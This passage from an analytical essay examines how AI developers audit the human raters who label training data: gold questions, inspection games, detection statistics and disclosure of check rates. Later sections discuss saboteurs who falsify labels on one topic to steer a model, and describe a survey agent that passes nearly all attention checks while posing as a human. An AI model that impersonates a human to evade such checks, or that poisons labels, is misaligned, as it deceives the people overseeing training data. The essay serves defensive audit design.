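Telling raters about their own failures, as visible gold does, would make the threat more believable. A developer could also publish the number of failed audits each month without identifying which items it had checked. Visible signs of monitoring may matter more for raters because they usually work from home, where they can't see a manager. A field experiment with remote workers gave some support to this idea.

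The comparison is weaker on verification. The call centre could phone a donor and ask whether they had made a pledge, but a developer auditing a preference label often has only a second opinion. Deducting pay for each disagreement would therefore punish some people for honest opinions and encourage others to guess what the auditor wants.

Being watched also helps only with tasks people are able to do. Nurses know how to clean their hands, and the call-centre staff knew which pledges were false. A reviewer looking for a subtle security hole in a long program may read more slowly when watched but still miss it. As AI models take on harder work, more of their supervisors' mistakes will probably be of this kind. Visible gold might help by showing reviewers what they missed, if the developer knows the answer.

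None of these studies included people who wanted to do damage. The call-centre staff cheated to earn a little more, and some cheated less when cheating was likely to cost them money. An adversarial supervisor might not care about losing a day's pay, and could use feedback on visible gold items to learn which kinds of items the developer checks.

A developer could run a version of the call-centre experiment on its own raters. It would audit everyone's ordinary labels at the same rate but tell each randomly chosen group about a different share of its failed labels. If labels got worse in the groups told about fewer failures, the reports must have been keeping people careful or teaching them to label better. To separate these two effects, the developer could tell another group only how many of its labels had failed, with no details to learn from.

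## When does it pay to reveal how often, and what, is checked?

A developer benefits from telling supervisors how often it checks their work when they would otherwise guess too low. Revealing which items it might check helps mainly when it has too few checks, or too small a penalty, to keep supervisors careful on everything. Both conclusions come from economic theory about people who care only about money and effort, so they apply better to a bored rater than to a conscientious or hostile one.

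### The deterrence condition

A rater can either read a pair of answers properly or skim it and click. A self-interested rater will read it if

chance of a check × chance that the check catches skimming × loss from being caught > effort saved by skimming

Suppose a rater earns $18 an hour and saves 20 seconds, worth 10 cents, by skimming a pair. If 5% of pairs are gold questions, and a rater who clicks at random gets half of them right, skimming a pair has a 2.5% chance of being caught. A missed gold question would therefore have to cost the rater more than $4 to deter skimming, because 2.5% of $4 is 10 cents.

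That is probably more than the rater earns for the pair, but the loss can include future work. If one miss raises the chance of losing a $2,000 project by one percentage point, it costs the rater $20 on average. The effort saved is largest on long and difficult items, so a scheme that keeps raters careful on short answers can fail on long ones.

The rater acts on what they believe about these numbers. If they have never heard of the checks, they put the chance of one at zero, so the left side of the condition is zero however large the penalty is. The developer can still catch people with hidden checks, as the call-centre company did when its audits found false pledges but did not discourage people from making them.

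### Naming the items that might be checked

Teachers who know what will be on an important exam may teach only that. In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, Lazear (2006) asked when it is still better to announce the contents, and compared the problem to deterring speeding. If a few police officers hide along a long road, the chance of a fine at any one point may be too low to slow anyone down. Announcing where they are at least slows drivers there. Lazear concluded that people who find learning hard need to know exactly what the test requires, while a vaguer standard gets better results from more able students.

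The same reasoning applies to labels. Suppose a batch of 100 items contains 5 checks, skimming an item saves 1 unit of effort, and a check always catches skimming. The developer can say that the checks could be anywhere, or name 50 items and say that all the checks are among them.

| Penalty | Where the checks could be | Expected loss per skimmed item | Items done carefully |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | All 100 items | 0.75 | 0 |
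| 15 | 50 named items | 1.5 on those, 0 on the rest | 50 |
| 25 | All 100 items | 1.25 | 100 |
| 25 | 50 named items | 2.5 on those, 0 on the rest | 50 |

With the smaller penalty, raters do half of the batch carefully if the developer names 50 items, and none of it if the checks are kept secret. Naming 50 items under the larger penalty halves the amount of careful work that secrecy would get. The developer must still hide which 5 of the 50 named items are the checks, or raters will do only those 5 carefully.

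Naming 74 items would work better than naming 50. With a penalty of 15 and five checks spread over 74 items, the expected loss from skimming an item is just over 1, slightly more than the effort saved, so raters would do all 74 carefully. At 75 items the loss only equals the effort saved, and beyond that they would skim everything.

Raters also differ in how much they save by skimming. Suppose some are fast readers who save only 0.5 units per item. With a penalty of 15 and secret checks, the expected loss of 0.75 keeps them careful on all 100 items, while slower readers skim everything. If the developer names 50 items, everyone does those carefully and skims the rest. Secrecy is therefore better if more than half of the raters are fast readers, which is similar to Lazear's distinction between students.

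Unlike a school, which wants its students to learn the whole syllabus, a developer can buy fewer labels. If raters are going to skim 50 of the 100 items, the developer can put its five checks into a batch of 50 instead and get the same number of careful labels. It then pays for half as many items, and no skimmed labels get into the training data.

The developer could also concentrate its checks at certain times. *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2005) showed that short, randomly timed periods of unusually heavy surveillance can be part of the best strategy for police who want to minimise crime. With a penalty of 15, a developer could pick half of its batches at random, announce 10 checks in each, and put none in the others. Raters would do the checked batches carefully, and the developer would know which batches to trust.

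### Why inspectors choose at random

Inspection games are mathematical models of an inspector who can't check everything and a person who wants to break the rules. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) traces them to work on arms control in the 1960s.

In the labelling example with a penalty of 25, raters are careful if the developer checks more than 4% of items, because 4% of 25 is 1. But checks cost money, so if every rater were careful, the developer would be tempted to stop checking. Raters would then start skimming, and the developer would have to resume checking. Neither side can settle on a predictable choice. In the stable outcome, the developer checks 4% of items at random, which leaves raters indifferent between reading and skimming. They skim just often enough to make the checks worth their cost.

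The right odds of a check can change over time if people can see the checks as they happen. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) gives an example with two periods, such as two days. The inspector can visit only once, and the other person gains 1 by cheating successfully and loses 1 if caught.

If the inspector tossed a coin to choose the day, the other person would wait. Half the time the inspector would come on the first day, and the other person could then cheat safely on the second, for an average gain of one-half. The inspector does better by coming on the first day with a probability of one-third. Someone who cheats on the first day then succeeds two-thirds of the time and is caught one-third of the time, for an average gain of one-third. Someone who waits can cheat safely one-third of the time and otherwise behaves, so their average gain is also one-third.

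Visible gold creates a similar problem. Raters who know that a batch contains exactly five gold questions, and have seen the answers to five, can skim the rest without being caught. The developer can avoid this by giving every item an independent 5% chance of being a gold question, so raters can never be sure that no checks remain.

The inspector can do better still by announcing the odds of a check. In von Stengel's model, if the inspector publicly commits to the same random schedule, the person being inspected obeys the rules as long as any inspections remain, instead of sometimes cheating. In the labelling example, a developer that commits to checking 4.1% of items makes reading a better choice than skimming on every item, so the skimming stops with almost the same number of checks as before.

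Raters have to believe that the developer will check as often as it says, since a developer with careful raters could save money by quietly checking less. Von Stengel's inspector uses a roulette wheel or another device whose odds can be verified. A developer might similarly ask an outside auditor to draw the items to be checked. This is a good argument for disclosing the check rate while keeping some other details secret.

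### When people have to guess the rate

If a developer doesn't announce the check rate, raters have to guess it, and a wrong guess can make them more or less careful. Suppose the true rate is 5%. With a penalty of 15, raters who guess 10% expect to lose 1.5 per skimmed item and work carefully, but they would start skimming if they learned the true rate. With a penalty of 25, raters who guess 2% expect to lose only 0.5 per skimmed item and skim, but they would work carefully if they knew the rate was 5%.

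Keeping quiet about low checking rates would not hide them if developers usually announced high ones, because raters would learn to treat silence as a sign that checks are rare.

Uncertainty about the odds of being checked can also matter when people's guesses are right on average. Many people respond differently to odds of "somewhere between 0% and 10%" than to odds of exactly 5%. In *Ambiguity about Audit Probability, Tax Compliance, and Taxpayer Welfare*, Snow and Warren (2005) showed that making the chance of a tax audit more uncertain increases honesty among people who dislike unknown odds and reduces it among people who like them. Experiments have found both kinds of people, and a tax authority can't tell them apart. Snow and Warren therefore doubted that creating uncertainty was an effective policy.

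Choo, Fonseca and Myles (2014) included an unknown audit rate in a tax experiment with 200 students, 200 people who paid their tax through a third party and 120 self-employed taxpayers. The students were the least honest group and reacted most to changes in the rules, especially to not knowing the audit rate. The survey warnings tested on students may therefore have had bigger effects than they would on experienced workers.

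Outside the laboratory, people rarely know the odds of punishment. Salmon and Shniderman (2019) suggest that this may partly explain why field research gives mixed results on whether a higher chance of punishment reduces crime.

According to *Tax Compliance After an Audit* (2022), taxpayers who have just been audited think another audit is less likely, when their behaviour doesn't affect who gets audited. Economists call this the bomb-crater effect, after the idea that soldiers shelter in craters because they think a shell won't land in the same place twice. A rater who has just seen the answer to a gold question might take less care for the same reason.

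The effect reversed when taxpayers could reduce their risk of an audit by reporting more income. They learned to do so, and they became more honest after an audit. This suggests that a developer could tell raters that each missed gold question will lead to more checks and that good work will lead to fewer. The developer would still have to check everyone sometimes, or a patient saboteur could do good work until the checks stopped.

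### Paying raters by their gold scores

Lazear's example treats each item as a separate choice, but developers usually judge a rater on many items together. Liu and colleagues analyse this as a principal-agent problem, in which an employer pays someone whose effort it can't observe. The employer can estimate the rater's effort only from their answers to the gold questions. For example, if a rater gets 85% of clear-cut gold questions right, the best estimate is that they read 70% of the items and guessed on the rest, because half of the guesses would be right (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85).

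The employer pays a bonus if the estimate reaches a pass mark. The rater first decides whether the job is better than the alternatives, then chooses the level of effort that best balances expected pay against work. The employer sets the pay and the pass mark with both decisions in mind.

Bad luck makes the scheme expensive, because a rater who works well enough can still miss the bonus by getting a few gold questions wrong, and people who dislike risk will want higher pay to make up for that. Adding gold questions reduces the role of luck, but slowly. Under the best scheme, the chance of an unlucky failure shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(*n* log *n*), where *n* is the number of gold questions, so going from 50 to 200 would cut it by a little more than half. The chance would shrink exponentially if raters stayed safely above the mark, but as the test becomes more precise, they can work closer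 to it.

An employer could instead pay a small amount for each correct gold answer. *How Humans Help LLMs* compares both schemes with an ideal one in which the employer can see effort directly. When the employer pays per correct answer, its loss relative to that ideal shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, so the same increase in gold questions would cut the loss by three-quarters. No other kind of contract does better as *n* grows. Raters also have no pass mark to aim at, although Liu and colleagues point out that the employer has less control over how much effort raters choose.

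Both schemes need gold questions with clear answers. If careful raters split evenly between two answers, their choices look the same as random clicking, and the gold question gives no information about effort. The gold questions must also resemble the other items, or raters can earn the bonus by working carefully on the gold questions alone.

Liu and colleagues tested the second requirement in their trial with 90 raters. Each rater chose the safer answer in nine pairs, two of which were gold, and half the raters saw the gold pairs with an instruction added. All the raters knew that a bonus worth half the base pay depended on an attention check that looked similar to the other questions.

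| Type of gold question | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, if both gold answers were right | Accuracy if at least one was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Looked like the other pairs | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Contained an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The gaps of 11.1 and 7.0 percentage points amount to about 0.8 and 0.5 of a question per person. With so few people, the difference between the gaps could easily be due to chance. The raters with instructed pairs who passed were 90% accurate on the other pairs, so few of them can have looked only for the instructions.

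The experiment also doesn't show that the bonus made anyone more careful, because everyone could earn it. The incentive was fairly large. Someone who clicked at random had a one-in-four chance of getting both ordinary-looking gold questions right, so careful reading would have raised their expected pay by about a third. Testing the theory would require another group with the same gold questions and no bonus.

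### When the AI is nearly always right

Gold questions become much less useful when a supervisor reviews an AI model's answers instead of judging from scratch. A lazy reviewer can accept every answer, and an ordinary gold question will reveal this only if the model got that item wrong, which happens less often as the model improves.

Suppose a reviewer saves 1 unit of effort by accepting an answer without reading it, and the developer checks 5% of items. If the model is wrong 10% of the time, the reviewer's loss from being caught must exceed 200 units to deter this. If the model is wrong 1% of the time, the loss must exceed 2,000 units. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who call this problem the human-AI contracting paradox.

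Yin, Su and Li (2026) proved in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that if pay depends only on how often people's final answers are correct, the cost of keeping them careful grows without limit as the model's error rate approaches zero. The same is true of more elaborate pay schemes that reward people for agreeing with each other.

Their solution is for the developer to make the AI assistant give a wrong answer on a random share of tasks and pay a bonus to anyone who corrects it. If 5% of tasks contain a planted error that a careful reviewer would find, a bonus of more than 20 units is enough, however accurate the model is. Reviewers know the rate and the bonus but not which tasks contain planted errors. This disclosure is essential because reviewers who knew only that the model was usually right would have little reason to look for mistakes.

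In experiments with survey and protein data, a method that combined planted errors with careful selection of items cost about 70% to 80% less than other methods for the same statistical precision. But Yin and colleagues simulated the reviewers, assuming that they would respond to pay as the theory predicts and would find every error if they made a full effort. The second assumption is reasonable for a wrong label on a photo, but not for flaws the reviewer can't see.

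### Where the theory fails

Many people work carefully even when they gain nothing by it. The MTurk workers who needed only 70% on easy gold questions got about 94%, and at the call centre with no visible audits, most of the staff sampled didn't increase their false pledges. Telling people like this which items might be checked could do harm, because raters who might have done all 100 items properly could conclude that 50 of them don't matter. A developer should therefore find out how careful its raters already are before making such an announcement.

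Adversarial supervisors are a bigger problem for the theory. They may never mislabel a gold question, and if the developer does catch them, they lose a job they may have taken only to do damage. Raising the penalty from 15 to 25 would make little difference to them, and a list of the 50 items that might be checked would show them which items they could mislabel without being caught.

Other supervisors may want to push the model towards their own opinions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes methods of combining people's preferences so that nobody gains by misreporting their own. Suppose a developer averages five people's ratings of how harmful an answer is. Someone whose honest rating is 60 can raise the average by saying 100. If the developer uses the middle rating instead, and the other four are all below 60, the exaggeration does not change the result. Such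 methods can make the finished model worse, partly because they may ignore how strongly people feel.

The survey also covers payments for questions with no known right answer, which reward honest opinions by comparing each person's answers with other people's. These payments also depend on people wanting the money. For someone who doesn't, checks are useful mainly for detection, which depends on how many checks the developer can afford.

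## How many checks does it take to find a careless or a hostile supervisor?

A developer needs about 100 gold questions per person to catch nearly all fairly careless raters without removing many careful ones. With 20, it will miss about 40% of the careless ones. A hostile supervisor who falsifies one label in a hundred is much harder to find, especially if they can recognise the checks.

### Why one missed question proves little

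Suppose a rater gets a share *e* of gold questions wrong, and missing one doesn't affect the chance of missing the next. The rater then gets *k* questions in a row right with probability (1 − *e*)^*k*. An otherwise careful rater who clicked at random on a quarter of the pairs would have an error rate of about 15%. At that rate, the chance of getting every question right is 85% for one question, 20% for ten and 4% for 20.

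The developer could remove anyone who misses at least one of 20 gold questions, which would catch 96% of these raters. But a careful rater with a 3% error rate also has a 46% chance of missing at least one. If 50 out of 1,000 raters are careless and the rest are careful, the developer would remove 48 careless raters and about 430 careful ones.

The table shows what happens with other rules, again assuming that 5% of raters are careless.

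| Gold questions | Misses needed for removal | Careless raters caught | Careful raters flagged | Share of flagged raters who are careless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 96% | 46% | 10% |
| 20 | 3 | 60% | 2% | 60% |
| 20 | 4 | 35% | 0.3% | 87% |
| 60 | 6 | 90% | 0.9% | 84% |
| 100 | 9 | 97% | 0.3% | 94% |

If a developer asks 20 gold questions and removes anyone who misses three or more, it will remove about 30 careless people and 20 careful ones. Careless people make up 60% of everyone removed, but only 41% of those with exactly three misses. The overall figure is higher because nearly everyone with five or six misses is careless. The developer could instead give people with three misses more gold questions and remove only those who did much worse.

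The 60% also depends on what share of all raters are careless. If only 1% were, 22% of the people flagged would be careless, and if 20% were, 88% would be. A developer usually doesn't know that share, so it can't be sure how likely a flagged rater is to be careless.

Pooling results over time makes it much easier to tell careless raters from careful ones. Three batches of 20 questions make 60, which is enough to catch 90% of careless raters while flagging fewer than 1% of careful ones. For 1,000 raters, this takes 40,000 more gold answers than a single batch. It also delays the decision. If 5% of items are gold, each rater will have done 1,200 items before the developer decides, compared with 400 for a single batch. The developer can discard a careless rater's labels afterwards, but it will already have paid for them.

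These figures assume that mistakes are spread evenly. A tired rater might do the last hour of every day badly, and gold questions given only in the morning would miss that.

### Stopping when the evidence is clear

A fixed-length test wastes questions on people whose results are already obvious. The developer could instead keep a running score for each rater and stop when it is high or low enough to judge them. The score starts at 1. The developer multiplies it by 5 after each miss, because the careless rater is 5 times as likely to miss as the careful one (15% against 3%), and by 0.876 after each correct answer, because the careless rater is 0.876 times as likely to answer correctly (85% against 97%).

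If the developer removes people whose score rises above 320 and clears those whose score falls below 0.03, it would make about as few mistakes as with 100 fixed questions. Someone who missed the first four questions would be removed, and someone who got the first 27 right would pass. On average, both careful and careless raters would need fewer than 50 questions. The statisticians Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no equally reliable test for deciding between two such possibilities needs fewer observations on average. Raters in between would need more questions, about 95 for someone who misses 7% or 8% of gold questions.

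Raters can also become careless after passing, so the developer has to keep checking, and each check is another chance for a false alarm. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) studied this problem in AI models that grade other models' answers. A common practice is to repeat an ordinary statistical test, with a nominal 5% false-alarm rate, every time a new result arrives. When nothing had changed, this raised an alarm in 75% of the data streams.

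Li's alternative uses the same mathematics as the running score. If a rater's true error rate is 3%, the chance that the score ever reaches 50 is at most 1 in 50, however long the project lasts. A developer could therefore check the score after every gold question and still remove at most 2% of its careful raters.

However, a good record can delay the detection of a later lapse. After 100 gold questions with three misses, a rater's score would be about 0.0003. If the rater then became careless, the score would take around 90 more gold questions to reach 50, compared with around 30 for someone who was careless from the start. The developer can reset scores periodically, but each reset creates another chance of falsely flagging a careful rater.

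### What the checks cost

Every gold question replaces an item that could have produced a new label. Bragg (2018), in *Self-Improving Crowdsourcing*, built a program that decides when to test each worker. In simulations, it tested new workers several times, then about once every six questions, and gave extra tests to anyone who got one wrong.

Bragg also tried the program on real answers from MTurk workers, who had matched names in sentences to Wikipedia pages. Each policy could use 3,857 answers in total:

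| Policy | Answers left as labels | Accuracy of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| No tests | 3,857 | 79.8% |
| Seven tests for each new worker | 2,895 | 87.5% |
| Tests chosen by the program | 2,656 | 90.8% |

The program used nearly a third of the answers for tests and raised accuracy by 11 percentage points. In two other sets of answers, accuracy rose by only about 3 points, mostly because the poor workers left early anyway. In one of these sets, more than two-thirds of the answers were used for tests. Whether so much testing is worthwhile depends on how bad the workers are, which the developer learns only by testing them.

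Developers often choose a fixed percentage of gold questions instead. CrowdFlower, a crowdsourcing company, recommended 10% to 20%, according to Bragg. For people who estimate quantities such as prices, *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing* gives a rule of thumb, reported by Hettiachchi and colleagues, that the number of gold questions should be the square root of the number of labels a worker gives. That would be about 32 for someone who labels 1,000 items and 10 for someone who labels 100. The rule is for deciding how much weight to give each person's estimates, and removing someone requires stronger evidence.

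The number of gold questions matters more than their share of the work. Under CrowdFlower's rule, someone who does 1,000 items gets 100 to 200 gold questions, which is plenty, but someone who does 100 items gets only 10 to 20. Liu and colleagues recommend a few tens to a hundred. A project like PrivacyAlign, with only six pairs per person, has to rely on screening and written reasons instead.

### When there is no clear right answer

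Without clear gold questions, a developer can have an expert audit ordinary preference labels, but the expert has to check many more labels than gold questions. *How Humans Help LLMs* calculated how many labels an expert would have to inspect to tell whether an annotator was paying full attention or skipping a set share of the items. In three of the four datasets, the expert would need between 100 and 500 labels. If an annotator labels 1,000 pairs a week, weekly audits of that size would be impractical, and a company that could afford them could hire the experts to do the labelling instead.

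This is difficult because many pairs are close calls. Suppose 90% of careful people, experts included, prefer answer A. A fully attentive rater will agree with the expert 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), and one who clicks at random on a fifth of the pairs will agree 75.6% of the time. If only 60% prefer A, the figures are 52% and 51.6%, and telling those apart would take an enormous audit. Most preferences in the fourth dataset were clear, so it needed far fewer labels.

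Repeated items avoid this problem, because they compare each person's answers with that person's own earlier answers. If an attentive person gives the same answer twice 95% of the time, someone who clicks at random on a fifth of the pairs will do so 86% of the time, however much other people disagree. *How Humans Help LLMs* therefore recommends repeated items over expert audits for preference labels. But the calculation depends on attentive people rarely changing their minds. Given the inconsistency that Ghafouri and colleagues found, a developer would first need to measure how consistent its careful raters are.

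Another option is to compare each rater with the majority, which turns every item that several people labelled into a check. But this penalises people who are right when most others are wrong, and a group of hostile raters can coordinate their answers to change the majority.

### A saboteur who falsifies one label in a hundred

Suppose a saboteur gives false answers on a random 1% of items, does the rest properly, and can't tell which items are checks. The chance of passing 100 checks is 0.99^100, or 37%, so the developer has a 63% chance of catching at least one false answer. It would need about 300 checks for a 95% chance.

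If the saboteur recognises some of the checks, perhaps because they have appeared before, those checks are useless, since the saboteur will answer them honestly. This gives a measure of what secrecy is worth:

| Share of the 100 checks recognised | Checks that can still work | Chance of catching a false answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 63% |
| 50% | 50 | 39% |
| 80% | 20 | 18% |
| 95% | 5 | 5% |

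If the saboteur recognises 80% of the checks, the developer would need 500 of them per person to get back to 63%. Keeping secret which items are checks therefore reduces the number needed by 400 per person in this example. Announcing that checks exist does not change the number needed, unless it helps the saboteur recognise the checks.

Catching a false answer also doesn't prove that a rater is a saboteur, because careful raters miss gold questions too. Someone who makes honest errors on 3% of labels and falsifies another 1% will miss about 4% of gold questions. The developer would need about 1,700 gold questions to tell this person from an honest rater with the same error rate as reliably as 20 identify a careless one. If 5% of items were gold, the saboteur would have labelled 34,000 items by then.

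Very clear gold questions reduce this problem but don't eliminate it. Suppose careful people miss only one question in 1,000, and one of a developer's 1,000 raters is hostile. If the developer gave each rater 100 checks and flagged everyone who missed any, it would catch the saboteur about two-thirds of the time but also flag about 95 careful people. A miss is therefore a reason to examine the person's other labels on the same subject, but it is much too weak as evidence for an accusation.

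Asking the rater about a suspicious label also may not show whether it was a mistake or sabotage. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped people's choices between texts, and the participants missed 91% of the swaps. An honest rater might similarly defend a label given by accident, and would then be hard to distinguish from a saboteur defending a false one.

### Sabotage in a single subject

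Random checks are even weaker if the saboteur cares about only one subject. Suppose 10 of a rater's 1,000 pairs concern a particular politician, and the rater labels those 10 falsely and the rest honestly. If the developer adds 50 gold questions with the same mix of subjects, there is a 39% chance that at least one concerns that politician. In practice the chance is probably lower, because developers choose gold questions that have clear answers, and political questions often don't. If the false labels depend on a rare phrase in the prompt, the gold questions might never include it.

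Five gold questions about that politician would almost certainly expose the rater, but the developer would have to guess the subject in advance. Asking five questions on each of 100 subjects would take 500 questions per person. The developer could use fewer by concentrating them on subjects where false labels would do the most harm, such as the security of computer code. This leaves other subjects less protected, so it makes sense only if sabotage there would matter less.

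The developer also has to analyse the results by topic. Li simulated a decline in quality in only one topic. A monitor that pooled all the topics never detected the decline, even when it sampled 30% of the items for careful grading, while one that kept a separate score for each topic detected it at the same sampling rate. But separate scores require stronger evidence, because each one adds another chance of a false alarm. To keep the overall chance below 5%, a single score has to reach 20 before the developer acts, but with 20 topics each score has to reach 400.

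The harm from sabotage depends partly on how many false labels it takes to change a model. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) reviews mixed results on this. One proof shows that an attacker who adds false data may need a large amount of it to mislead the training. But other research found that reversing a small, carefully chosen set of existing labels can push a model towards the behaviour an attacker wants.

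General damage seems to take far more corrupt labels. In Wu's experiments with reward models, the strength of the reward signal fell by half only when between one-sixth and one-third of the labels were corrupt. But the usual measure of a reward model's accuracy barely changed, so a developer that relied on it might not notice the damage. When half the labels were corrupt, using the reward model to pick the best of several answers worked no better than picking one at random.

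Dividing the work among many people limits the harm a saboteur can do, even if no check finds them. A saboteur controls 0.2% of the labels about the politician if 500 raters label 10 pairs each, but half of them if two specialists split the same work evenly. However, the developer may still need specialists for difficult subjects.

### What does a passed check prove?

Passing a few checks rules out only the worst raters. Someone who has passed *k* checks without a miss could still have an error rate of up to about 3/*k*, because a person with that rate would have a 5% chance of passing them all. The limit is about 14% after 20 checks, which is almost as high as the error rate of the careless rater above, and about 3% after 100.

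A recent labelling project shows how little a few checks can establish. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) recruited eight people through Prolific to label comments on the TikTok accounts of German political parties. The annotators answered two yes-or-no questions about each comment: whether it referred to immigrants or immigration, and whether it portrayed them negatively. The comments were mixed with instructional manipulation checks, which told the annotators which two answers to give.

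All eight annotators began with a trial of 50 comments, and the pass mark for the checks was 80%. Hakimi and colleagues excluded one annotator who got two out of three right, or 67%. With only three checks, a single slip is enough to fail. A careful person who slips on 3% of checks would fail about 9% of the time, but someone who ignored 30% of the comments and clicked at random on those would pass almost half the time. Two correct answers out of three are compatible with a true pass rate anywhere from about 9% to 99%, so we can learn very little about that annotator from the result.

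Another annotator passed the checks but agreed little with the others about which comments were negative. This annotator's average agreement with them, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.13, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Hakimi and colleagues excluded this person as well. The six remaining annotators averaged 0.49 on the same question in the next phase.

The low agreement might have come from carelessness between checks, a misunderstanding of the question or a different view of what counts as hostile. An earlier trial suggests that the task can also cause low agreement. Ten other annotators answered one broad question, whether each comment was anti-immigrant, and their agreement was only 0.175 on a similar measure. Hakimi and colleagues then split the question in two, and agreement was much higher. If they had removed annotators for disagreeing in the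 earlier trial, they might have blamed them for a badly designed question.

The six remaining annotators passed every check in the main phase, which had about 3 checks per 100 comments, or roughly 33 per person. They still disagreed a lot. Pairwise agreement on the second question ranged from 0.22 to 0.59, and one annotator labelled comments as anti-immigrant noticeably more often than the others. The checks showed that the annotators were reading the comments, but not whose judgement was best. To test the quality of the labels, Hakimi and colleagues had an expert label 120 of the comments without seeing the annotators' answers. The expert agreed with the majority on 88% of them, which is good evidence that the combined labels were sound.

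Careless people also get through screening in surveys. The polling firm YouGov conducts the Cooperative Election Study, a large annual survey of Americans, and removes people who answer too fast, skip too many questions, repeat the same answer too often or write nonsense. An analysis of the remaining respondents examined their support for two pairs of contradictory proposals. One pair was to always allow abortion as a matter of choice and to make it illegal in all circumstances. The other was to increase and to decrease the number of police.

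In 2020 and 2022, 5% to 6% of respondents supported both proposals in each pair. About 2% did so in both pairs, and another 7% to 8% in only one. The true number of careless people could be higher, because someone who clicks at random will support both proposals in a pair only a quarter of the time. Two pairs would therefore detect 44% of such people (1 − 0.75²).

But some of those who contradicted themselves may have been paying attention. In the 2021 survey, the researchers asked a random group of people who had supported both police proposals whether they had meant to, and 53% said yes. Being asked didn't make people more careful, since 33% of those who were asked later contradicted themselves about abortion, compared with 35% of those who weren't.

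The careless respondents hardly affected the overall results but had a large effect on small groups. Of the 839 people in the 2022 survey who said they were transgender, 29% had contradicted themselves at least once, about three times the rate in the whole sample. Some had probably ticked that box by accident. When the researchers removed everyone who had contradicted themselves, Biden's lead over Trump among transgender voters grew from 59 to 69 percentage points.

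The same thing could happen with rare but important labels. Suppose one chatbot answer in 200 is dangerous, and 2% of ratings are random clicks on "safe" or "dangerous". The random clicks would mark 1% of all answers as dangerous, while the careful ratings would correctly mark about 0.5%. Two-thirds of the "dangerous" labels would then be wrong. A developer that needs accurate labels for rare dangers should have a second person check each "dangerous" label, because no realistic number of gold questions will remove every careless rating.

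## What happens to secret checks when people recognise them or hand the work to an AI model?

A secret check stops working on anyone who recognises it, and most standard checks can't distinguish a careful person from an AI model. Attention checks are especially weak, because a well-instructed AI agent passes nearly all of them. Records of typing and pasting work better, as do hidden instructions that only a model would follow. Hidden instructions have caught hundreds of careless chatbot users even when the method was public knowledge, but an agent whose designer knew which tests it would face was never caught.

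### How secrecy wears out

Many attention checks come from a small set of published items, so people who take a lot of surveys learn to spot them. Gold questions are specific to a project, but a developer can prepare only a limited number and has to reuse them. Suppose a developer has 1,000 visible gold questions and shows each rater a random 50. Twenty raters who compared notes would together have seen about 640 of them. With 10,000 gold questions, they would have seen less than a tenth, but few developers could prepare that many.

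Workers can sometimes identify gold questions even if nobody reveals the answers. *All That Glitters Is Gold* (Checco, Bates and Demartini, 2018) used data from a real crowdsourcing platform to show that workers who pool information can work out which questions are probably gold, even when the questions are randomly ordered or computer-generated. In a later experiment, workers who had this information spent more time on the suspected gold questions but didn't completely neglect the others, and their work improved overall. A leak may therefore do little harm if workers are only a bit lazy. An adversarial supervisor, however, would use the same knowledge to decide which labels to falsify, so the checks they recognised would not catch them.

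The weakness comes from the limited size of the gold set, so developers can defend against it by enlarging the set and replacing questions sooner, as Tseng and colleagues recommend. They can also audit ordinary labels, choosing which ones to check after the work is finished so that workers have nothing to recognise.

In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, Leib Litman, a co-founder of the survey company CloudResearch, describes social networks where survey takers swap advice on getting into surveys and getting paid for them. He also found people buying and selling MTurk worker IDs. A bought account presumably comes with the seller's record, so a buyer could meet a requirement such as PrivacyAlign's 99% approval rate on the strength of someone else's past work.

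Litman's team studied MTurk workers whose answers were so poor that they seemed to come from bots. It showed them pictures of objects that have different names in American and Indian English, and 96% of the problem workers gave the Indian name, such as "brinjal" for eggplant. Video interviews confirmed that the workers were people. The pictures worked because nobody would have recognised them as a check, but anyone who has read about them can now give the American names.

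### An agent that passes attention checks

Workers don't need to recognise a check if an AI model can answer it for them. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an agent that takes online surveys by itself. It answers each survey as an invented person with a given age, income, education and home state, and keeps a record of its answers so that later ones are consistent. It also imitates human reading times, mouse movements and typing errors. The agent ran on OpenAI's o4-mini, which is much weaker than today's best models. Its roughly 500 words of instructions didn't explain how to answer particular questions.

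Westwood tried several kinds of check:

| Kind of check | Examples | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Attention checks | Follow an instruction, answer a question about a passage, promise to pay attention | Passed 5,990 of 6,000 |
| Impossible claims | Say whether you have visited the moon | Never made one |
| Tasks that are easy for AI but hard for people | Quote the US Constitution exactly, write a program in Fortran | Declined 97.7% of them |
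| A direct question | Type 17 if you are human, or the first digits of pi if you are an AI model | Typed 17 every time |

The 6,000 trials covered 20 published attention checks, each run 300 times with a new invented person each time. The agent's 99.8% pass rate applies only to these trials, which were part of a larger series of 43,800 tests. The agent also made some mistakes that could have revealed it was an AI. For example, it knew 75% of US state capitals, which Westwood considers unrealistically high for a typical person.

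Passing an attention check therefore no longer shows that a person is present, and can even be weak evidence that the rater is an AI agent. In a test by Prolific, only 86% of people passed a set of four attention checks. An agent with the pass rate Westwood reported would pass four such checks 99% of the time. If 10% of a company's raters were agents like this and the company kept only the raters who passed, agents would make up 11% of those left.

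Gold questions have a similar problem. Liu and colleagues select the pairs on which a reward model is most certain, and a chatbot would probably get those right too. Even if the chatbot's labels were good, the developer could have bought AI labels directly for less. It pays people because they make different mistakes from a model. If the chatbot resembles the model under supervision, it may share that model's blind spots and approve the mistakes the developer most needs people to catch.

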